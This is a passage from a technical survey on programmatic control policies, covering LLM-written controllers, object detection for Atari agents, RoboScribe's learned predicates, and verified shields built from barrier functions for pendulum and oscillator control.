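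Code to Control beat WorldCoder and a similar planning method on nine of the ten MuJoCo tasks, and it beat a planner with access to the true simulator on six. But that planner is a weak standard, since it scored 42.5 on balancing a pole, where Code to Control scored 1,000. A more informative test would be to run the same random search on the raw sensor readings. Ahmed and colleagues note that random search was already known to compete with reinforcement learning on these walking tasks. They don't report what it achieves without the language model's terms, so it is unclear how much the model contributed.

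In Flappy Bird, Code to Control searched for the controller's constants only after the physics changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 first wrote controllers that kept the bird alive for the full 20,000 steps. PPO needed about 2 million training steps to play comparably, 93 times as many as Code to Control used. All three final programs still survived with stronger gravity or a narrower gap between the pipes. In three of the five cases where an unchanged program failed, refitting the constants restored full survival. Refitting did not work for reversed gravity, where flapping would presumably push the bird the wrong way and the rules themselves have to change.

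*Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether tuning a program's constants helps. Its language model, Qwen 2.5 Coder with 7 billion parameters, is small enough to run on two consumer graphics cards. It receives two of the best programs so far and writes a new one. A text-matching tool then replaces every number in the program with an adjustable parameter, and a search tunes these parameters for 100 steps before the program is scored. The tuning runs on the CPU while the model writes the next programs on the graphics cards, so it adds almost no time.

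| Task | Motor commands | Language model alone | With tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pendulum | 1 | 533 | 591 |
| Catch a ball in a cup | 2 | 575 | 755 |
| Two-legged runner | 6 | 159 | 252 |
| Four-legged robot | 12 | 62 | 181 |
| Simulated Unitree A1, walking backwards | 12 | 34 | 153 |

The versions with and without tuning had the same amount of time. Tuning raised the return by 11 percent for the pendulum and more than quadrupled it for the Unitree A1. One possible explanation is that a language model can guess a few reasonable numbers for one motor, but with 12 motors it has many more chances to get one badly wrong. Without tuning, a program with the right structure but poor constants gets a low score, and the search may discard it.

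The pendulum program shows the structure clearly:

```
if |angle from upright| > 0.48 then torque = sign(speed)
else torque = 9.437 * sin(angle) - 2.746 * speed
```

When the pendulum is far from upright, the controller pushes in the direction of the swing, which adds energy. Within about 28 degrees of upright, it switches to a rule that balances the pendulum. (The first constant is positive because the published code measures the angle in the opposite direction to the speed.) Tuning can also leave useless code in a program. The ball-in-cup program tests whether a distance is greater than −12.071, which is always true because a distance can't be negative.

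A language model isn't always necessary. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, combine random edits to a program with Bayesian optimisation of its constants, and use neither a language model nor a neural teacher. Their system, ProRL, schedules jobs on factory machines so that the last one finishes as early as possible. The program doesn't assign the jobs itself. At each step it chooses one of five established rules, such as "shortest processing time first". One program that ProRL found is

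```
if 1.00 + 0.79*LD - 0.84*AM + 1.20*AO - 0.84*JD - 1.84*ST > 0
then most work remaining
else if -1.11 - 0.24*LD + 1.66*AM + 1.35*AO - 1.98*JD + 1.46*ST > 0
then least operations remaining
else shortest processing time
```

AM and AO are the shares of machines and operations that are available. LD, JD and ST measure the balance of the load, the remaining job times and the shortest remaining operations. If AO is 0.4, ST is 0.9 and the other three are 0.5, the first sum is −0.62 and the second is 0.46, so the program picks the job with the fewest operations remaining.

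Hu and colleagues report that ProRL performed strongly against both fixed rules and neural networks on eight public sets of scheduling problems, even when limited to 100 training episodes. On large problems, it came close to or beat a standard solver that had an hour per problem. ProRL's language is tiny and its rules already contain most of the scheduling logic, so random search has much less to discover than in Karel. That expertise comes from the people who wrote the rules and chose the five measurements, whereas a language model draws its expertise from text.

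### Revise a program or start again?

Anyone who relies on a language model to write controllers has to decide how to use a limited number of calls. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) studies this decision in simulated hot steel rolling. A hot slab passes between rollers up to 25 times, and before each pass the controller chooses how much to thin it, how long to wait and how fast to roll. The reward depends on the thickness reduction at each pass, the steel's grain size and temperature, and the number of passes.

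In each iteration, the language model proposes three strategies in words, chooses one and writes it in Python. The simulator runs the program in eight scenarios and returns a separate score for each part of the reward, so the model can identify which part, such as temperature, is the problem. Siboni and colleagues ran 52 independent searches, 49 of them with Gemini 2.5 Pro, for a total of 730 iterations.

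The best program scored 55.5, well above the 41.0 of a simple controller with three hand-written rules. But only one of the 52 searches found that program, and the median search had a best score of 30.4, lower than the hand-written controller's. Some of the searches were very short, which lowers the median. Because the top score was so rare, the result of a single search is a poor guide to how well this method usually works.

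Half the searches found their best program by the fourth iteration. That might suggest stopping there, but searches of 10 to 20 iterations made the best use of a fixed budget. Single attempts wasted the benefit of revision, and searches of 30 iterations spent too long on small improvements. If every search stops after L iterations, the expected number of iterations needed to reach a target score is

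E[min(X, L)] / P(X ≤ L)

where X is the number of iterations that one search would need. The numerator is the average length of a search, including those that give up, and the denominator is the share that succeed. If searches last 8 iterations on average and a fifth of them succeed, the expected cost is 8 / 0.2 = 40 iterations. For a target of 50 points, the best cutoff was 19 iterations, at an expected cost of 76. With a cutoff of 30, the cost rose to 140.

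Nobody knows the best cutoff in advance, so Siboni and colleagues also tried a standard schedule of restarts, with searches of 5, 5, 10, 5, 5, 10 and 20 iterations, and so on. In simulations based on their data, this schedule needed 111 iterations on average to reach 50 points. When they ran it with the language model, revision improved on the first program in 14 of the 15 searches. In the other search, the first program scored 50.0 and no later revision beat it.

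They also found that keeping several programs works better than relying on one. On 81 test jobs, the best single program scored 60.9. Choosing the best of 18 programs for each job raised the score to 65.1, and a set of just four gave 90 percent of that gain. A simulated job takes less than a second, so a factory could try all four in simulation before rolling and use the best one, provided the simulator is accurate.

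The set of four was also safer on jobs outside the range used in the search. The best single program never finished 5 of 42 such jobs, while the set of four failed on one. In one of those failures, the target was 2 mm and the slab had reached 5.400015 mm. The machine allowed a cut of up to 3.4 mm, but 3.400015 mm remained, so the program's finishing rule did not apply. Another rule set a cut of 0.5 mm, which the simulator ignores because it is under 1 mm. The slab's thickness did not change, so the program repeated the command until the job ran out of passes. The formal safety checks missed this because they did not require the program to make progress.

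### Code that competes with a language model

*AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to write code that checks whether the model's own moves in text games are legal, but in one experiment the model writes the whole policy. The method keeps every version of the program in a tree and can revise any of them, rather than always revising the latest or starting again. It draws a random estimate of how promising each version is and revises the one with the highest estimate. Estimates for versions with few trials vary more, so these versions are still sometimes chosen.

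During training, a program scores 0 if it makes an illegal move and otherwise 0.5 + 0.5r, where r is the game's reward from 0 to 1. A program that makes only legal moves but earns no reward therefore scores 0.5, which encourages learning the rules before learning to play well. Training took 89 revisions per game on average, with a limit of 256.

On 16 one-player games, the programs had a mean reward of 0.870. GPT-5.2-High, a much larger language model that reasons at length before each move, had 0.844. Yet the programs won only 3 games, lost 5 and tied 8. These are the games with the largest differences:

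| Game | Program | GPT-5.2-High |
|---|---|---|
| Peg Jump | 1.000 | 0.429 |
| Fifteen Puzzle | 0.597 | 0.183 |
| 2048 | 0.912 | 0.745 |
| Bandit | 0.459 | 1.000 |

The programs' higher mean depends on a few large wins. Without Peg Jump, GPT-5.2-High would be ahead by about 0.01. Because of the cost, GPT-5.2-High also played each game only 5 times, against 20 for the programs. Each program was developed over dozens of practice rounds on its own game, while GPT-5.2-High had no such training. Developing a specialized program is sensible for anyone who needs to play one game many times. Running the programs cost almost nothing, while testing GPT-5.2 with and without long reasoning cost about $640. This comparison leaves out the cost of writing the programs.

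Taken together, these experiments make it hard to say when revision works, because the language models, the feedback and the tasks all differ.

| Experiment | Language model | What happens to the first programs |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-GS, Karel | GPT-4-turbo (April 2024) | random edits; the model's own revisions stalled after two rounds |
| Bosio and colleagues, robots | Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | the model rewrites good programs, and a search tunes the constants |
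| Siboni and colleagues, steel | mostly Gemini 2.5 Pro | the model revises, with a score for each part of the reward |
| Lou and colleagues, text games | Gemini 2.5 Flash | the model revises any earlier version |
| Ahmed and colleagues, Atari | Claude Haiku 4.5 | the model revises the latest version |
| Ahmed and colleagues, MuJoCo | Claude Opus 4.8 | a search fits the constants, with no revision of the terms |

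The early finding that revision stalls comes from the oldest dated model in the table, so it may not hold for newer ones. Newer models may also write better first programs, which would leave less for search to improve. The evidence for tuning constants separately is stronger, because Bosio and colleagues tested the same small model with and without it, but the benefit could shrink for models that choose numbers better.

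Lou and colleagues left two-player games out of this experiment because such games often require a player to reason about its opponent's policy. If that policy is a program, another player could in principle read it or run it to predict the next move. Game theorists study this situation under the name *program equilibrium*. Suppose two players would both do well by cooperating, but each is tempted to cheat. Each can submit the program "if the other program is identical to this one then cooperate, else cheat". Both then cooperate, and neither gains by submitting something else, because the programs would no longer match and the other would cheat. Players with neural policies could do the same only if they could predict each other's behavior from the weights. Language models make such programs easier to write and perhaps to read, but a program that other players can read is also easier to exploit.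 *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey, describes GenSwarm, which generates policies for groups of robots, but generating code for a group is a different problem from having its members read one another's code.

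## Can programs control systems that see only images or raw sensor readings?

The Pong controller from Code to Control aims for `ball_y + 5 * ball_speed_y`, but an Atari game outputs a picture, not a value for `ball_y`. Neural policies for Atari usually read the last four frames, each shrunk to 84 × 84 greyscale pixels, for a total of 28,224 numbers. Each number is the brightness of one pixel, so different numbers change when the ball moves. A formula can compute the ball's height from these numbers, but a search through short programs is unlikely to find it, and a tree of brightness tests would need separate branches for each place the ball might be.

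Something has to turn raw input into values such as "front is clear" in Karel or "distance from the centre line" in the racing programs before the program can use them. Researchers call the link between a name and the thing it stands for *symbol grounding*. In 2018, Verma and colleagues tested only programs with ready-made inputs, although their racing simulator can also supply a camera view. They named perception as a natural next step. Since then, the usual approach has been to run an object detector first and pass its output to the program. Some systems also learn the program's *predicates*, which are true-or-false tests on the objects, and let the program call neural networks as skills.

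### Finding the objects first

Code to Control gets its object lists for Atari from *OCAtari*, a tool that Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) built for this purpose. One of the tool's two methods for finding objects searches the picture by colour and position. In Pong, the opponent's paddle has the same colour as the scores, but the tool can tell them apart because the paddle always stays inside a known rectangle. This method can't find an object that is blinking or hidden behind another.

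The other method reads the emulated console's 128 bytes of memory instead of the picture. To work out what each byte means, Delfosse and colleagues had people and trained networks play the games, and looked for bytes that changed along with the objects' positions. Reading the memory is about 50 times as fast as searching the picture, and it also tracks hidden objects.

Neither method would work for a robot with a camera, because someone has to write the colour rules for each game and the real world has no memory to read. A more general system has to learn to find objects. Detectors are often graded by their F1 score,

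F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

where P (precision) is the share of reported objects that are really there, and R (recall) is the share of real objects that the detector reports. A detector with a precision of 0.9 that misses half the objects scores 0.64. On seven Atari games, the memory method averaged 94 percent, while two learned detectors, SPOC and SPACE, averaged 77 and 31 percent. Atari objects are hard to detect because many consist of only a few pixels.

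Even an object list with no errors can leave out something the program needs. OCAtari treats walls as background, which is harmless in Pong, but a program that plays Ms. Pac-Man from the object list gets no information about where the maze walls are.

### What a learned detector costs

Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024) built a complete chain from pixels to rules in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*. An improved version of SPACE, trained without labels on frames from random play, draws boxes around the objects. A clustering step sorts the boxes into types, such as "ball" and "player", and a tracker matches them to the boxes in the previous frame. Fixed formulas then compute distances and speeds. A neural network learns to play from these numbers, and a further step converts the network into if-then rules that vote on each action.

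These are the best average scores with objects from OCAtari and with objects from the learned detector. The maximum is 21 in Pong and 100 in Boxing.

| Input | Policy | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCAtari objects | neural network | 19.0 | 97.0 |
| Detected objects | neural network | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| OCAtari objects | rules | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Detected objects | rules | 14.4 | 51.8 |
| Pixels | neural network | 16.4 | 90.3 |

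In Boxing, using the learned detector lowered the rules' score by 39 points. In Pong it seems to have lowered the score very little, but each figure is the best of four versions, and the other three sets of Pong rules based on detected objects all scored below zero. One of them came from a network that scored 16.8, so the conversion to rules lost 24 points. The main problem was therefore the conversion in Pong and the detector in Boxing. Small differences mean little because each version had only five test episodes.

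The detector's F-score was a poor predictor of how well the system would play. It was higher on Boxing than on Pong, where the detector often missed the ball, yet the system lost far more points on Boxing. On a third game, Skiing, the detector mistook many trees for the player, and Grandien and colleagues doubted that a policy could use its output.

It also matters when the detector is added. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), which introduced the framework behind this system, notes that performance drops if a learned detector replaces OCAtari only after training. Training the policy with the detector in place helps, presumably because the policy can adapt to the detector's usual mistakes.

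### A ball that vanishes for two frames

A program that uses velocities can turn a brief detection failure into a larger one. Suppose the ball in Pong falls by 3 pixels per frame, and the detector misses it in frames 2 and 3. The program computes the ball's speed as its current distance from the top of the screen minus its previous distance.

The software has to give the program something for the missing ball. One option is zero, which is what Grandien and colleagues enter for missing objects. Another is to repeat the last known height. If the software does this before the program computes the speed, the paddle's targets are:

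| Frame | True height | Target, ball seen | Target, zeros | Target, last height repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 118 | 118 | 118 |
| 2 (missed) | 106 | 121 | −515 | 103 |
| 3 (missed) | 109 | 124 | 0 | 103 |
| 4 | 112 | 127 | 672 | 157 |
| 5 | 115 | 130 | 130 | 130 |

If zeros replace the missing positions, the ball seems to jump from 103 to 0 in frame 2. The program computes a speed of −103 and a target of 0 + 5 × (−103) = −515, far above the screen. In frame 4 the ball seems to jump back, so the program computes a target far below the screen, the third wrong target caused by the two missed frames.

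Repeating the last height leads to exactly the same moves here, although it looks much more sensible. The paddle can only go up, go down or stay, so the distance to the target doesn't affect its move. Suppose the paddle is at 118 and moves 4 pixels per frame. With either method, it goes up in frames 2 and 3 and down in frames 4 and 5, ending at 118. If the detector had detected the ball in every frame, the paddle would have ended at 126.

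A better option is to assume that the ball keeps its last speed. The software then fills in 106 and 109, and every target is correct. This fails if the ball bounces off a wall while it is missing, because the prediction continues in the old direction. Grandien and colleagues suggest adding a *Kalman filter* to their tracker. It predicts positions in a similar way but also weighs each prediction against the new detection according to how reliable each one is.

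The program can also handle a missing object itself, for example by keeping the paddle still until the ball reappears. In Code to Control, Ahmed and colleagues warn the language model in its prompt that objects may disappear between frames, and they found that some of the useful revisions added code for this case.

### Learning the predicates and the skills

Robot programs usually rely on hand-made parts for acting as well as for seeing. A program that moves a block might test "holding the block" and call "close gripper". Qiu and Zhu's maze programs called networks already trained to walk. Such parts often suit only one robot, since a test for "holding", for example, is useless for a robot that can only push.

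*Abstraction Refinement-Guided Program Synthesis for Robot Learning from Demonstrations* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboScribe, a system that learns both the predicates and the skills. For each task, it receives 50 demonstrations that someone recorded by steering a simulated gripper by hand. The demonstrations show where the objects were at each moment but don't mark the stages of the task. RoboScribe also receives a target position for each object that has to move, and it can check whether the whole task is complete.

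Suppose the task is to lift a block to a point in mid-air. RoboScribe first trains one neural network to do everything, with a reward only at the end. This usually fails, because the network rarely picks up the block by chance. RoboScribe then takes the states just before success in the demonstrations and compares them with states from the failed attempts. It fits a decision tree that separates the two groups, using distances and angles between objects, and might find

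distance(gripper, block) < q1

where q1 is a learned threshold. This predicate becomes a subgoal, and RoboScribe trains one network to reach it and another to go on from there. If a stage still fails, RoboScribe divides it in the same way.

The predicate also provides a more gradual reward, q1 minus the distance. If q1 is 2 cm, a gripper 10 cm from the block gets −8 and one 5 cm away gets −3, so the network gets feedback on its progress long before the gripper reaches the block.

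To build a tower, the robot has to repeat these stages for each block, in the right order. RoboScribe writes a loop when a predicate it has already learned for one block also separates success from failure for the others. To find the order, it asks why the demonstrator moved each block when they did. The states in which they were moving that block are positive examples, the states before and after are negative ones, and RoboScribe searches for a condition that separates them. In plain words, the result is

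```
while there is a block b that is not at its target,
      and every block with a lower target is at its target:
    grasp(b) until distance(gripper, b) < q1
    place(b) until distance(b, target of b) < q2
```

Here `grasp` and `place` are neural networks, each with two hidden layers of 256 units.

Cui and colleagues tested RoboScribe on simulated tasks such as stacking five blocks and putting three cubes in a drawer. It did better than four methods that train neural policies with the help of demonstrations or a network built to handle several objects. Those methods almost always failed on most of the harder tasks. RoboScribe's programs needed only 2.2 to 5.6 refinements on average. On the single-block task, it succeeded at least 99 percent of the time with either 10 or 50 demonstrations.

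The loop can run for any number of blocks, but the networks inside it limit how tall a tower the program can reliably build. After training on towers of four, the program built towers of five in 55 percent of trials and towers of six in 15 percent. If every block had the same chance of success, the result for five blocks would imply about 89 percent per block, and 49 percent for towers of six. The actual rate for six was far lower, probably because the networks never practised placing blocks that high. The comparison method, a neural policy trained on gradually taller towers, did slightly better than the program at the heights it had trained on but succeeded in less than 5 percent of trials on the taller towers.

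In another test, the robot had to push blocks into a line without letting one get in another's way. RoboScribe kept its networks and learned only a new loop condition from demonstrations in which the blocks were pushed in the right order. It succeeded in 86.3 percent of trials, compared with 81.3 percent for a neural policy trained further on the new layout.

Cui and colleagues didn't compare RoboScribe with other program-synthesis methods, because those start with hand-made parts. It is therefore unclear whether learned predicates work as well as good hand-made ones. RoboScribe also has to be given the type and 3D position of every object. Cui and colleagues point out that an object detector could supply this information, but their experiments don't include one.

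### What can still be proved and read

A proof about a program that reads an object list applies to the real scene only if the list is accurate enough. How accurate it has to be depends on the program. The target in the Pong program can be written as

target = 6 × (current height) − 5 × (previous height)

so if each height may be wrong by e pixels, the target may be wrong by as much as 11e. When Delfosse and colleagues evaluated OCAtari, they counted an object as correctly detected if its position was within 5 pixels. Two detections that pass this test could therefore move the target by 55 pixels. A program that simply aimed for the ball's current height would be off by at most 5, though it would react late.

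A short program helps here because anyone can work out the factor of 11 in a line of algebra. But they have to test the detector to learn how often it is off by 5 pixels or misses the ball, because the program doesn't contain that information.

The effect of mistaking one object for another is harder to bound, because the mistake can lead a correct program to the wrong goal. *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested agents guided by a *reward machine*, a small state machine that tracks progress through a task. The agents always succeeded when their observations had no noise. When noise was added, every failure in one of the two test worlds happened because the agent went to the wrong symbol, even though the reward machine matched the task perfectly.

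Neural skills limit proofs and readability in a similar way. The tower program shows which block the robot will pick up next but not how its arm will move. RoboScribe accepts a program when enough sampled runs succeed, which doesn't prove the program correct. Its predicates can also mislead a reader. Cui and colleagues call the first one "hold", but it measures only distance, and a gripper can be close to a block without gripping it. In one of five runs on a pushing task, the pushing network sometimes moved the arm away from the block too early, so a predicate grew to three conditions and the program became harder to read.

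Splitting a system into a detector and a program makes it easier to find the cause of a failure. Delfosse and colleagues argue that an object list lets people check whether a bad move came from a missed object, a misidentified one or faulty reasoning. But people can check the reasoning only if they can follow the rules, and Grandien and colleagues concede that theirs are hard to interpret. There are many rules, their conditions are long, and rules that recommend different actions can apply at once.

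## How does a verified program shield a neural network?

Many of the systems described so far include a large neural network, and proving anything about such a network is hard. A shield lets the designer leave the network unverified, because the proof only has to cover the small component that checks the network's actions.

### Traffic lights and water tanks

Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, proposed the idea for hardware designs that are too complex to verify. Their example is a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. A real one may coordinate with neighbouring lights and respond to pedestrian buttons, the time of day and the weather. Only a few of its properties are critical to safety:

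- The two roads never have green lights at the same time.
- Both lights are red when an emergency vehicle approaches.
- Green never passes from one road to the other without a moment when both lights are red.

The shield sits between the controller and the lights and corrects any output that would break a rule. It should interfere as little as possible. A shield that kept both lights red forever would satisfy all three rules, but no one would get across. If the controller outputs two green lights and no emergency vehicle is near, the shield can turn one of them red.

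Only the third rule needs memory, because the shield has to keep track of which road last had the green light. Bloem and colleagues therefore build the shield as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. Three states are enough for the traffic light rules: highway green, farm road green, and both red. The shield works with any controller, so an engineer can replace the controller without proving anything new.

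Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied this to learned policies in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). In one example, a policy opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank and tries to save energy. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and 1 to 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds.

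The shield doesn't let the valve open when the tank holds more than 93 litres. In three seconds, 6 litres may flow in while nothing flows out, which would raise the level from 93 to 99, or from 94 to 100. A rule that closed the valve at 99 litres would act too late if the valve had only just opened.

To find such limits automatically, the synthesiser treats the problem as a game against the environment. It marks every state that breaks a rule as lost. It then also marks as lost every state where, whatever the valve does, the worst possible inflow and outflow could lead to a lost state. It repeats this second step until it finds no more. In each remaining state, the shield allows exactly the actions certain to lead to another remaining state. The tank's game has 602 states, which fits 100 water levels times six valve situations, plus two states that end the game.

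A shield can give the policy a list of safe actions before it chooses, or check its choice afterwards and replace it if necessary. Checking afterwards also works for a network whose training is over, since the network itself doesn't have to change. (Both kinds can also run during training.)

### Why continuous systems need something else

A tank's water level can be rounded to 100 values without losing much, but a pendulum's angle and speed are harder to treat this way. Cutting each variable's range into 100 intervals and treating every combination as a state gives 10,000 states for the pendulum's two variables and 10^30 for a system with 15 variables.

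Large cells are also a problem because two states in the same cell can lead to different outcomes. The shield has to forbid an action if it is dangerous from at least one state in the cell, so if the cells are too large, it may forbid every action.

A few hand-written if-then checks would work on continuous values. But Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that such checks can reject a bad action without being able to supply a good one, apart from a fixed default that isn't always available. If a pendulum is already tipping over, for example, not pushing is a bad default because it lets the pendulum keep falling.

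The shield therefore needs a program that can always supply a safe action, and a formula that describes the states where this is true.

### A program and its proof

Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, find both automatically. One of their examples is an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor has to keep upright. The state consists of the angle from upright, η, and the speed of rotation, ω. A neural network has already learned to balance the rod, and the sketch for the program is

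a = θ1·η + θ2·ω

where a is the motor's push. The synthesiser looks for constants that make the program behave like the network without reaching an unsafe state, and finds

a = −12.05η − 5.87ω

This program pushes against the lean and against the motion. It is a PID controller without the integral term.

To prove the program safe, the method looks for a *barrier function* E, which assigns a number to each state s and meets three conditions:

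1. E(s) > 0 for every unsafe state.
2. E(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state.
3. E(s′) ≤ E(s) whenever the program takes the system from s to s′ in one step.

E starts at or below zero and never rises, so the system never reaches an unsafe state, where E would be positive. The states where E(s) ≤ 0 include every starting state and no unsafe state, and the program never takes the system out of them, so they form an inductive invariant. The argument covers runs of any length, simulated or not.

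A simplified pendulum with made-up limits shows how the proof works. Suppose the controller acts 100 times a second, angles are in radians, and one step is

η′ = η + 0.01ω

ω′ = ω + 0.01(10η + a)

The 10η is gravity, which pulls the rod over faster the more it leans. The pendulum starts with both η and ω between −0.3 and 0.3, and a state is unsafe if either one reaches 1.2 in size. (For the angle, that is about 69 degrees.) A function that works is

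E = 8η² + 2ηω + ω² − 1

Among the starting states, E is largest when η and ω are both 0.3 (or both −0.3), where it is 0.72 + 0.18 + 0.09 − 1 = −0.01. Its smallest value among the unsafe states is 0.26. When the program is in control, E changes in each step by about

−0.041η² + 0.004ηω − 0.094ω²

To see that this is never positive, rewrite it as

−[(0.2η − 0.01ω)² + 0.001η² + 0.0939ω²]

A sum of squares can't be negative, so E never rises.

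Solvers can find barrier functions in much the same way. The user specifies a polynomial with unknown coefficients, which is a kind of sketch, and the solver looks for coefficients that let it prove the three conditions using sums of squares. This works when the equations of motion are polynomials. A pendulum's equation contains a sine, so the user must first replace the sine with a polynomial approximation.

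### Computing one override by hand

While the system runs, the shield uses the equations of motion to predict the next state under the network's proposed action. If that state is inside the invariant, the shield allows the action; otherwise, it uses the program's action instead.

Suppose the simplified pendulum is at η = 0.3 and ω = 0.29, so it leans 17 degrees and is still falling. Here E is −0.022, just inside the invariant. The program's action would be

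−12.05 × 0.3 − 5.87 × 0.29 = −3.615 − 1.702 = −5.317

This table compares that action with three that the network might propose:

| Push | Next angle | Next speed | Next E | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 (network) | 0.303 | 0.340 | +0.056 | the program takes over |
| 0 (network) | 0.303 | 0.320 | +0.030 | the program takes over |
| −3 (network) | 0.303 | 0.290 | −0.006 | the network acts |
| −5.317 (program) | 0.303 | 0.267 | −0.033 | always safe |

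The push of −3 goes ahead even though it raises E from −0.022 to −0.006, because the third condition applies only to the program. The network can let E rise as long as E stays at or below zero, since the program can then take over safely at the next step.

The shield in this example is rather strict, since it blocks the push of +2 although the pendulum is far from 69 degrees. Changing the 1 in the formula to 1.25 would enlarge the invariant enough to allow this push. All three conditions would still hold, because E would be at least 0.01 in every unsafe state. The program and the proof method would stay the same, so how often a shield steps in depends a lot on how large an invariant the solver finds.

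The guarantee also depends on the equations being right. If the real pendulum is heavier than the model assumes, the next state may be outside the invariant even though the predicted state was inside it. The pendulum may still be safe at that point, but the proof no longer applies. A designer can allow for small errors by proving the conditions for a range of disturbances, though this usually makes the invariant smaller.

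### Two programs for one oscillator

Sometimes no single program in the sketch has a proof that covers every starting state. Zhu and colleagues handle this with a version of CEGIS, the loop that Solar-Lezama and colleagues used to fill holes in sketches. A counterexample in this version is a starting state that no proof covers yet, rather than an input for which the program gives a wrong answer, as in the original loop.

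The loop has four steps:

1. Pick a starting state that no invariant covers.
2. Fit a program to the network for a region around that state.
3. Look for an invariant. If the solver can't find one, halve the size of the region and go back to step 2.
4. Keep the program and its invariant. If some starting states are still uncovered, go back to step 1.

Their example is the Duffing oscillator, which behaves like a weight on a spring that gets stiffer as it stretches. With x for the position and y for the speed, the speed changes at the rate

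−0.6y − x − x³ + a

where a is the controller's push. The loop first finds the program a = 0.39x − 1.41y, with an invariant that covers only part of the starting region. One of the states outside it is x = 2.249, y = 2, where the weight is far out and still moving outwards. The second program, a = 0.88x − 2.34y, comes with an invariant that covers the rest. Joined together, they form

```
if E1(x, y) <= 0 then a = 0.39*x - 1.41*y
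else if E2(x, y) <= 0 then a = 0.88*x - 2.34*y
else abort
```

The barrier functions, E1 and E2, are polynomials of degree four. Both programs mostly push against the motion, the second more strongly. At the uncovered state, the first would push with −1.94 and the second with −2.70.

Switching between programs doesn't invalidate the proofs. If the oscillator starts under the second program and enters the first invariant, the first program takes over, and its proof shows that the oscillator stays there. When the combined program serves as a shield, the network can act whenever the predicted state is in either invariant.

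The loop is *sound*, meaning that any result it returns is correct. It stops only when the invariants together cover all the starting states, and each invariant has its own proof. However, it may never stop. This can happen if no program in the sketch is safe from a certain starting state, or if a program is safe but its invariant is too complicated for the chosen polynomials. The loop then keeps halving the region without finding a proof, and the user can't tell from a long run whether it will eventually finish.

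Other work also guesses a controller and then checks it. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) synthesises a controller together with the function that proves its properties. The alternative is to prove only that a suitable action exists in every state and find that action later, but the paper avoids this because current solvers scale poorly on such "for every state there is an action" questions.

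### How often the shield steps in

In one pendulum test, Zhu and colleagues tightened the limits to 30 degrees. The network alone broke them in 41 of 1,000 runs. With the shield, no run broke them, and the program overrode the network in 414 of 5 million decisions, or about once in 12,000. In a separate test with a limit of 23 degrees, the network alone failed 60 times, and the shield needed only 65 overrides.

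With numbers this low, the network probably needed correction only in a few rare states. Testing alone could easily miss such states, since a network that fails in 4 percent of runs has about a two-thirds chance of passing ten in a row.

The tests covered 15 benchmarks. The shield slowed the controllers by 2 to 21 percent, because it has to predict the next state and evaluate a polynomial at every step. On the hardest benchmark, the shield overrode the network 93,703 times. If that benchmark's runs were as long and as numerous as the pendulum's, this is less than 2 percent of all decisions.

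The proved program could control the system safely without the network, but on these benchmarks it took longer than the shielded network to bring the system to a steady state, on some tasks at least twice as long. The proof covers only safety, so a program that brings the pendulum upright slowly meets the three conditions just as well as one that does it quickly.

Xiong and Jagannathan (2021), in *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar gap with a different kind of shield. Their shielded networks earned 1.2 to 31 times the reward of the verified linear controllers alone. The comparison favours the networks, because they were trained with the shield in place and the linear controllers were designed only for safety.

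### Choosing the degree of the invariant

The user also has to choose the barrier polynomial's degree, which is its highest total power. In two dimensions, a polynomial of degree two like the one for the simplified pendulum describes an ellipse. If the region where the program is safe has an irregular shape, the largest ellipse that fits inside it leaves much of it out. The shield then overrides the network when it doesn't need to. Sometimes no ellipse can contain all the starting states and avoid all the unsafe ones, so the proof fails even though the program is safe.

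A higher degree allows more complicated shapes. Zhu and colleagues found that it led to fewer overrides, but the solver took longer to find the invariant, and the shield took longer to evaluate it at every step. A polynomial in n variables with degree up to d has

(n + d)! / (n! × d!)

coefficients. This is how the number grows for a pendulum and for a system with 15 variables, such as the platoon of cars that Xiong and Jagannathan use as a benchmark:

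| Degree | 2 variables | 15 variables |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 136 |
| 4 | 15 | 3,876 |
| 8 | 45 | 490,314 |

The solver can handle a degree-eight polynomial for the pendulum, but for the platoon it would have to find almost half a million coefficients. The designer may therefore have to accept a smaller invariant and more overrides.

In theory, polynomials are flexible enough for many such proofs. *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) studies randomly disturbed systems that must reach a target without passing through an unsafe state. It shows that, under certain assumptions, a polynomial barrier function can replace a continuous one and give the same guarantee. In practice, the degree of a suitable polynomial may be too high for the solver.

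### When the environment changes

A network trained to balance one pendulum may fail on a heavier or longer one. Its owner can retrain it, or keep it and build a new shield for the new pendulum. Zhu and colleagues tested the second option on several changed systems, including pendulums with a different mass or length, and built the new shields within minutes. Retraining a large network usually takes longer, and the retrained network still has no proof of safety.

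A new shield doesn't improve the network, which still proposes pushes suited to the old pendulum. The more often these pushes are wrong, the more the system depends on the slower program. If the change is large, it probably makes sense to build the shield first and then retrain the network, so that the system is safe during retraining.

Someone also has to notice the change and write the new equations. Until then, a shield built for the old pendulum will keep approving actions based on predictions that are no longer right.

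### Shields that switch over time

The search for barrier functions has trouble with large systems. Xiong and Jagannathan ran Zhu and colleagues' tool on 20 systems with linear equations of motion and small random disturbances. It found no verified controller within an hour for 13 of them.

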